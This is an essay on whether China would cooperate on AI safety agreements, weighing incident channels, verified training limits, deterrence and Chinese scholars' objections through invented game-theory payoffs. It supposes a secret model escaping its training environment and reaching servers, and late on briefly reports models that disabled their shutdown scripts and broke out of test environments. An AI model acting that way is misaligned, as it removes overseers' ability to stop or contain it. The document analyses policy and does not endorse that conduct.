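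Some also suspect that the talks are mostly for show. Both governments called their earlier AI talks "constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but little came of them. Each side also doubts the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

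Leaders probably do set up the channel partly for show, since they like to come home from a summit with an agreement. But a channel set up for show can still teach officials whom to contact in an emergency. The greater danger is that leaders will cite it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Outsiders could judge that claim more easily if leaders published a list of what counts as an incident, or said how many messages the channel had carried.

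### When a report reveals a secret

A country gives up little by reporting an AI incident only if the report reveals little of strategic value. Suppose a Chinese company is secretly training a model that is a year ahead of anything its rivals know about, and it escapes its training environment. A full report to Washington would reveal that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and perhaps which chips it runs on. The United States again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect an honest report to bring more restrictions.

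As an invented example, each report might be worth 1 unit to the government that sends it, because it keeps the other side's reports coming. Reporting a faulty shopping agent might do that government 0.1 units of harm, and reporting the secret model 10. The government would report the faulty agent and hide the secret model, although the other country most needs to know about the secret model. An American government with a secret model of its own would face the same temptation. So the channel is likely to work worst for the most dangerous incidents, unless leaders fear loss of control enough to report them anyway.

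A government could partly avoid this problem by reporting what the escaped model is doing without describing the model itself. It might list the servers the model has reached and explain how to block it, but leave out who built it and how. The recipient would still learn that the sender had a model capable of escaping and reaching those servers.

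## Agreements to slow down or limit AI development

An agreement to slow down AI development would have to prevent the kind of model that a government would leave out of its incident reports. It would require more from China than a phone line or a few engineers' time, but how much more depends on what the two countries agree to limit.

A slowdown would mostly require China to wait for any benefits of superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. China might not have to stop building data centres, since *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay about the scenario, argues that the world's computing power should keep growing under a deal.

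A limit on computing power would also require China to let foreigners count its chips and check how its companies use them. A cap set at the size of the largest American training runs might stop American companies before Chinese ones, which may have far less computing power. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year.

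China would give up little by agreeing to ban superintelligence if its leaders weren't trying to build it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do want to build it, though. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

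Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a ban has to cover a lot of other AI too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would limit the scale of training and stop dangerous research but leave today's safe uses alone. Under the treaty, Alibaba would have to give up its plan to build superintelligence, but Chinese hotels could keep using their chatbots.

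### A game with four outcomes

Suppose China and the United States each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives invented values for how good China's leaders think each outcome would be for China.

| | The United States holds back | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 3 (joint restraint) | 0 (China is left behind) |
| **China races** | 4 (China races alone) | 1 (joint race) |

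With these values, China should race whatever the United States does. Racing gets China 4 instead of 3 if the United States holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the United States races. If American leaders value the outcomes in the same way, both countries race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The priority claim, that Chinese leaders would give up some advantage to reduce the danger, can mean three different things in this game:

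- **Weak version:** China prefers joint restraint to a joint race.
- **Medium version:** China prefers joint restraint even to racing alone.
- **Strong version:** China would hold back even if the United States raced.

Only the weak version is true in the table, but that can be enough for an agreement if countries that break it are caught and punished. A penalty of 2 would reduce the value of racing alone to 2 for China, less than the 3 it gets from keeping the agreement.

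Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. If they have a 60% chance of catching China, the expected penalty is 1.2, which lowers the value of cheating to 2.8. Complying is worth 3, so China should still comply. At 40%, cheating is worth 3.2 and China should cheat, unless the penalty rises from 2 to more than 2.5.

The penalty could be a trade sanction, a cut in the supply of chips, or simply the United States starting to race again. If China broke a three-year agreement on the first day, it would get the benefits of racing alone until the United States found out, and those of a joint race afterwards. By these numbers, cheating would benefit China only if it stayed secret for more than two years. This assumes that China's head start wouldn't last. If AI can speed up its own development, a few months of secret work might give China a lead that the United States could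 never close, and the penalty would come too late.

### When fear has to replace enforcement

If nobody can verify compliance or punish violations, an agreement needs the medium version. Chinese leaders might think they would probably lose control of a model they rushed to build, even if nobody else was rushing. Racing alone might then be worth only 2 to them, and they would keep a promise they could break without punishment, as long as they expected the United States to keep its promise too.

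Trust matters here because China gets a payoff of 0 if it holds back while the United States races. When racing alone is worth 2, China does better by holding back only if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

A penalty of 2 reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, just as fear does in this example, so enforcement can substitute for fear. Enforcement also makes trust easier, because China has more reason to expect American restraint if the United States would also be penalised for cheating. An agreement that let Americans inspect Chinese data centres but didn't let China inspect American ones would lose this benefit.

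Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma. They think racing risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so states would be better off cooperating. They worry that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence could overthrow American democracy. The Party has a similar reason to worry, since a Chinese company or general with a superintelligence could overthrow it. But the medium version is about what Chinese leaders believe, and an argument that they should fear racing isn't by itself evidence that they do.

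The strong version requires much more, because Chinese leaders would have to prefer being left behind by the United States to a joint race. They might do so if they thought two racers would almost certainly lose control but a single racer might not. Hardly any serious proposal depends on this. The closest are proposals that the United States slow down first and expect China to follow, such as the pause Lifland recommends in reply to Amodei. Even these don't quite need the strong version, because China would choose after the United States had stopped. If the American pause were unconditional, China would have to prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and also trust the United States not to start again. If the United States threatened to resume unless China joined the pause, the weak version might be enough.

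Roussel and colleagues' model of a race between two states suggests that an unconditional US pause could be risky. The model has four "worlds". In Subversion, the leading country is frightened enough to pause and confident that it would still probably win, but the follower is less frightened, sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Preemption, which is most common when the countries are nearly level, both race. In Trust, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't. The model doesn't include penalties for cheating, so an enforced agreement might be possible where it predicts a race.

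*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also examines who stops first, using a model of two firms developing a technology that could permanently ruin them both. If the firms can monitor each other well, they eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming the other has stopped. If neither has much confidence that its rival is rational, they race until disaster. With moderate confidence, they may stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects.

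Better monitoring can at first make matters worse. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 468* that when firms learn of a rival's decision sooner, they lose less by waiting to see what it does. At moderate levels of trust, this can lead them to wait rather than stop immediately, and only much faster detection makes stopping immediately worthwhile again. Governments could sign a treaty that punishes whoever fails to stop on the agreed day, an option the firms in this model seem to lack.

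The table sets out what each kind of proposal needs from China.

| Proposal | Version of the priority claim it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A joint limit with inspections and penalties | Weak | A good chance of catching cheats, and the will to punish them |
| A joint promise that nobody checks | Medium | Trust that the United States will comply |
| An American pause that China is expected to copy | Medium, or weak if the pause is conditional | Confidence that the United States won't resume |
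| A Chinese slowdown whatever the United States does | Strong | Nothing from the United States |

### What MIRI's memo supports

MIRI's July 2026 memo of Chinese statements presents its quotations without spelling out an argument. A fair reconstruction might be:

1. Chinese officials and leading scientists have warned that AI could be dangerous, and some have mentioned losing control of it.
2. They have repeatedly called for international rules.
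3. So China wants to coordinate with other countries on the problem of AI.

The quotations support this modest conclusion fairly well, but they are far from an endorsement of the halt in MIRI's draft treaty. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang asked for a "global AI governance framework that has broad consensus as soon as possible". A framework with no limits on training would fully meet that request. In the Foreign Ministry statements that MIRI quotes, China supports talks on a UN institution to govern AI, which is also compatible with racing to develop AI.

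Vice-Premier Ding's warning about "reckless competition among countries" is the best evidence in the memo for the weak version. Someone who thinks competition is leading to disaster presumably prefers joint restraint to a joint race. But Ding didn't say what restraint he had in mind or what China would give up for it. Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons is an actual case of joint restraint, but neither country had much to gain by cheating on it.

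None of the quotations from officials supports the medium version, because none suggests that China would hold back even if it could get ahead by cheating. The strong version has no support either. Zeng Yi signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, but he was asking every laboratory to pause, and he doesn't decide what Chinese laboratories do.

MIRI's October revision of the memo adds a passage in which TC260, the standards committee, wrote that humans may lose control of AI as it improves itself. This is better evidence of fear than most of the older entries, but it doesn't address what China would give up. The revision also replaces MIRI's description of Xi as warning that AI "could escape human control" with a direct quotation. The quotation is more accurate, because Xi had only asked for better measures to prevent loss of control.

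These statements don't prove China trustworthy, but MIRI doesn't need them to. Scher and colleagues made verification a key part of the draft treaty because they assume that the parties don't trust each other. Such a treaty needs only the weak version and inspections that work. The "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" that Anthropic requested, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, would need the same if it applied to Chinese companies.

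The main gap in the memo is that it doesn't show whether China values joint restraint more than racing. If Chinese leaders preferred restraint, MIRI's treaty would have a chance. But they could have made every statement in the memo even if they preferred to race.

### Sceptics who expect China to cheat

Sceptics often infer from China's ambitions that it would not comply with an agreement. Roussel and colleagues give the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which pointed to Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu's plan for superintelligence and argued that a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be right about a unilateral moratorium, but it isn't evidence of what China would do under a joint one, which would also apply to Alibaba.

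Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, and because a country that is behind gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They think American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it.

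In terms of the game, they are claiming that China would rather race alone than have both sides show restraint. Even if they are right, the weak version could still be true, because the invented table already gives China this preference, and a penalty of 2 was enough to make it comply. Most countries would like their rivals to slow down while they carry on, and the United States is probably no exception. Wanting to win is a reason to expect cheating only if cheating would go unpunished.

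Dodge and Hochberg argue for that further premise. They say meaningful verification is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no difference in the equipment. They also describe how badly the United States enforces its existing limits on chips. In one case, Singapore charged three men who had allegedly misrepresented the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

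This argument is serious, but it is stronger against some agreements than others. An inspector can't easily tell what a company will do with a model, so a ban on harmful uses would be very hard to check. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check, because those runs need huge numbers of advanced chips. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says that inspectors could begin with fairly crude methods borrowed from nuclear agreements. Later, he says, chips could report their location and stop working unless someone renewed their licence every month. Bourgon admits that engineers still have to make such chips hard to tamper with, but he argues that if a whole data centre stopped reporting, the other country would at least know where to look.

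Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, and think that good enforcement could preserve their advantage for up to ten years. If Washington could track chips that well, it could use the same information to enforce an agreement, though it would still need access to China to track the chips made in Chinese factories.

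Detecting violations of a treaty does not ensure that they will be punished. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it but did not do enough to stop it. An American president who discovered Chinese cheating might likewise let it continue to save the agreement or avoid a crisis before an election. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would expect almost no penalty for cheating.

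McGuire is also doubtful, and thinks an effective agreement is unattainable as long as China believes it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisal for breaking its word. He wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that China would then want limits on American AI, and would be more likely to comply because it would fear detection and punishment. McGuire disagrees with MIRI mainly about how to create the conditions under which China might keep an agreement.

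His evidence about China's present attitude comes partly from the 2024 AI talks. The United States sent technical experts to explain the shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. This is good evidence that Beijing cared more about chips than about those risks, but weaker evidence that it would reject joint restraint, because nobody at the meeting proposed it.

### Deterrence without either claim

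Some arguments for holding back don't need Chinese leaders to fear loss of control or to give anything up for safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival that tried to dominate it with superintelligence. It might begin with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs, and could eventually bomb its data centres. Put as an argument:

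1. A country with the only superintelligence could dominate every other country.
2. A nuclear power would rather attack the project than be dominated.
3. Both sides know this.
4. So neither makes an open attempt to get there alone.

The three writers also worry about loss of control, but the threat would work even if everyone were sure that the superintelligence would obey its owner perfectly. A rival has at least as much to fear from a superintelligence under its owner's control as from one that is not.

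Deterrence changes the payoffs much as a penalty does, but nobody has to sign an agreement. If racing alone leads to explosions at China's data centres, China's payoff from it is no longer 4. Mistakes would also do much more harm, because a country might attack a harmless project or respond to an attack with a larger one.

Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to warn the United States against racing. They argue that China or Russia might rationally attack an American project before it was finished, hoping to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide the project from them, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning. In that last case, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

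So a Western writer who relies on deterrence doesn't need to quote Xi on human control. But premises 2 and 3 raise other difficulties, because Chinese leaders would have to notice an American project in time and believe that they could damage it, and Americans would have to believe that they might try. If Chinese leaders don't see AI as a race to superintelligence, they may not be watching for the moment when deterrence would require them to attack.

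### A freeze that keeps the leader ahead

In the table, the assumed value of joint restraint to China is 3. This may be far too high for an agreement that holds both countries at their current level of AI development, because China is behind and would lose its chance of catching up.

Chinese leaders would probably object to an agreement that kept China in second place. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The article adds that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of being locked into second-tier status. McGuire reports that leading military strategists in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Much of the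 Chinese response to Amodei's proposal in September made the same complaint.

Suppose an agreement would freeze a rival's lead over China, reducing the value of joint restraint to China from 3 to 0.5, while a joint race is still worth 1 because China might catch up. China would then prefer a joint race to this agreement, even if it were sure the rival would comply. Inspections and penalties wouldn't help, because they only make a country keep an agreement it has a reason to sign.

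McGuire's "maximum pressure" would make the race less attractive to China. If stricter export controls reduced the value of the race to China from 1 to 0.2, China would prefer an agreement worth 0.5. But an agreement that China accepted only under pressure would need much closer monitoring than one it liked, because China would have far more to gain by cheating. If racing alone is worth 4, the penalty for cheating has to exceed 1 when joint restraint is worth 3, and 3.5 when it is worth only 0.5.

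Another reply is to set a common ceiling instead of freezing each country at its present level. China could keep improving its models until they reached the ceiling, while American companies waited. McGuire estimates the gap at eight months, so this might not take long if China could get enough chips. A common ceiling would end the American lead for as long as the agreement held. This makes it more attractive to China but harder to win support for in Washington, where many people want to keep the lead.

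Staged limits would let both countries test an agreement before they risked much on it. On Clearer Thinking, Bourgon suggests starting with a rule that neither country's companies publish models with dangerous abilities, which is easy to check because anyone can see what they publish. The governments could later warn each other of large training runs and count their chips, then finally move them into monitored data centres. China could leave at any stage if the United States used the process to pull further ahead.

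The burden of the first step would fall mainly on China, because most leading American companies already keep their models private. Bourgon himself points out that China's openness makes sense for a country that is behind, because it helps the rest of the world compete with the leader. If China gives up that openness, it will probably want something in return, such as access to more chips.

Sharing the benefits could reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. If the United States gave China medicines, computing power or looser export controls worth 2 units, China's payoff from joint restraint would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and the penalty would have to exceed only 1.5. McGuire rejects looser controls because China could take the chips, catch up and then break the agreement. A compromise would be to supply computing power a little at a time, from data centres that both countries could inspect,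 so that each side would lose little if the other cheated.

If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries would restart the race with far more chips than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes collapse as a bigger danger than a secret project. It recommends preparing to limit computing power if the agreement collapses, a plan it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

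China's leaders would also care less about their country's position if they became frightened enough, because catching up is worth little if the winner gets a superintelligence that kills everyone. In Bourgon's words, "Nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control." Whether China fears uncontrollable AI therefore matters most for the agreements that are least fair to China. Leaders who thought a joint race had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe would probably insist on a ceiling they could reach, but if they thought the chance was 50%, they might accept an agreement that left China in second place.

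### Chinese doubts about copying nuclear arms control

Western proposals often borrow from nuclear treaties, which some Chinese scholars think is a mistake. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (苏若林、贾开, 2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue this most fully in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy").

Su and Jia argue that strict control of AI would sacrifice far more than control of nuclear weapons does, and would probably fail. AI is useful in almost every industry and spreads through open-source software. It depends on algorithms, data and computing power, whereas bomb-makers need scarce uranium or plutonium and large, visible facilities. Dodge and Hochberg agree that nuclear-style inspections don't suit AI, but conclude that the United States should cut off China's supplies. Su and Jia say such blockades push a rival to develop its own technology, and cite DeepSeek as an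 example of one failing.

Su and Jia write that regulators of nuclear technology know what the danger is but may not know where it is, while with AI nobody can predict either. They call this "shared ignorance" (共同无知). Rival powers therefore lack an agreed line that neither should cross. Su and Jia also note that events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed governments to control nuclear weapons, and that AI has had no such crisis. McGuire makes the same observation about China, and adds that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements within nine months of the Cuban crisis.

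Both objections are weaker against a limit on the largest training runs than against a general system for controlling AI. Training a leading model requires many advanced chips, which are scarce and come from few suppliers. Since Su and Jia wrote, developers have also reported models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and broke out of test environments. Governments could at least begin to set limits on such behaviour, although there is much else they would still not know.

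The political part of Su and Jia's argument is harder to answer. They warn that comparisons with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remind late-developing countries of the limits it placed on them. These countries may then hurry to develop AI before anyone can write similar rules, in which case talk of a treaty could speed up the AI race.

Su and Jia don't speak for the government. They want scholars to pay less attention to superintelligence and doomsday, so they may be less worried than some officials. But their warning about latecomers resembles what McGuire reports about military strategists and what Tong Zhao says about Chinese strategists in general, which makes it more likely that Chinese negotiators would share that concern.

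China's history could encourage its leaders to develop AI quickly. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested one before 1967. A Chinese leader might reasonably conclude that it is better to have a technology before countries agree on rules for it. Setting the same limit on AI for every country would weaken that incentive, because a country that reached the limit late would have the same rights as one that reached it early.
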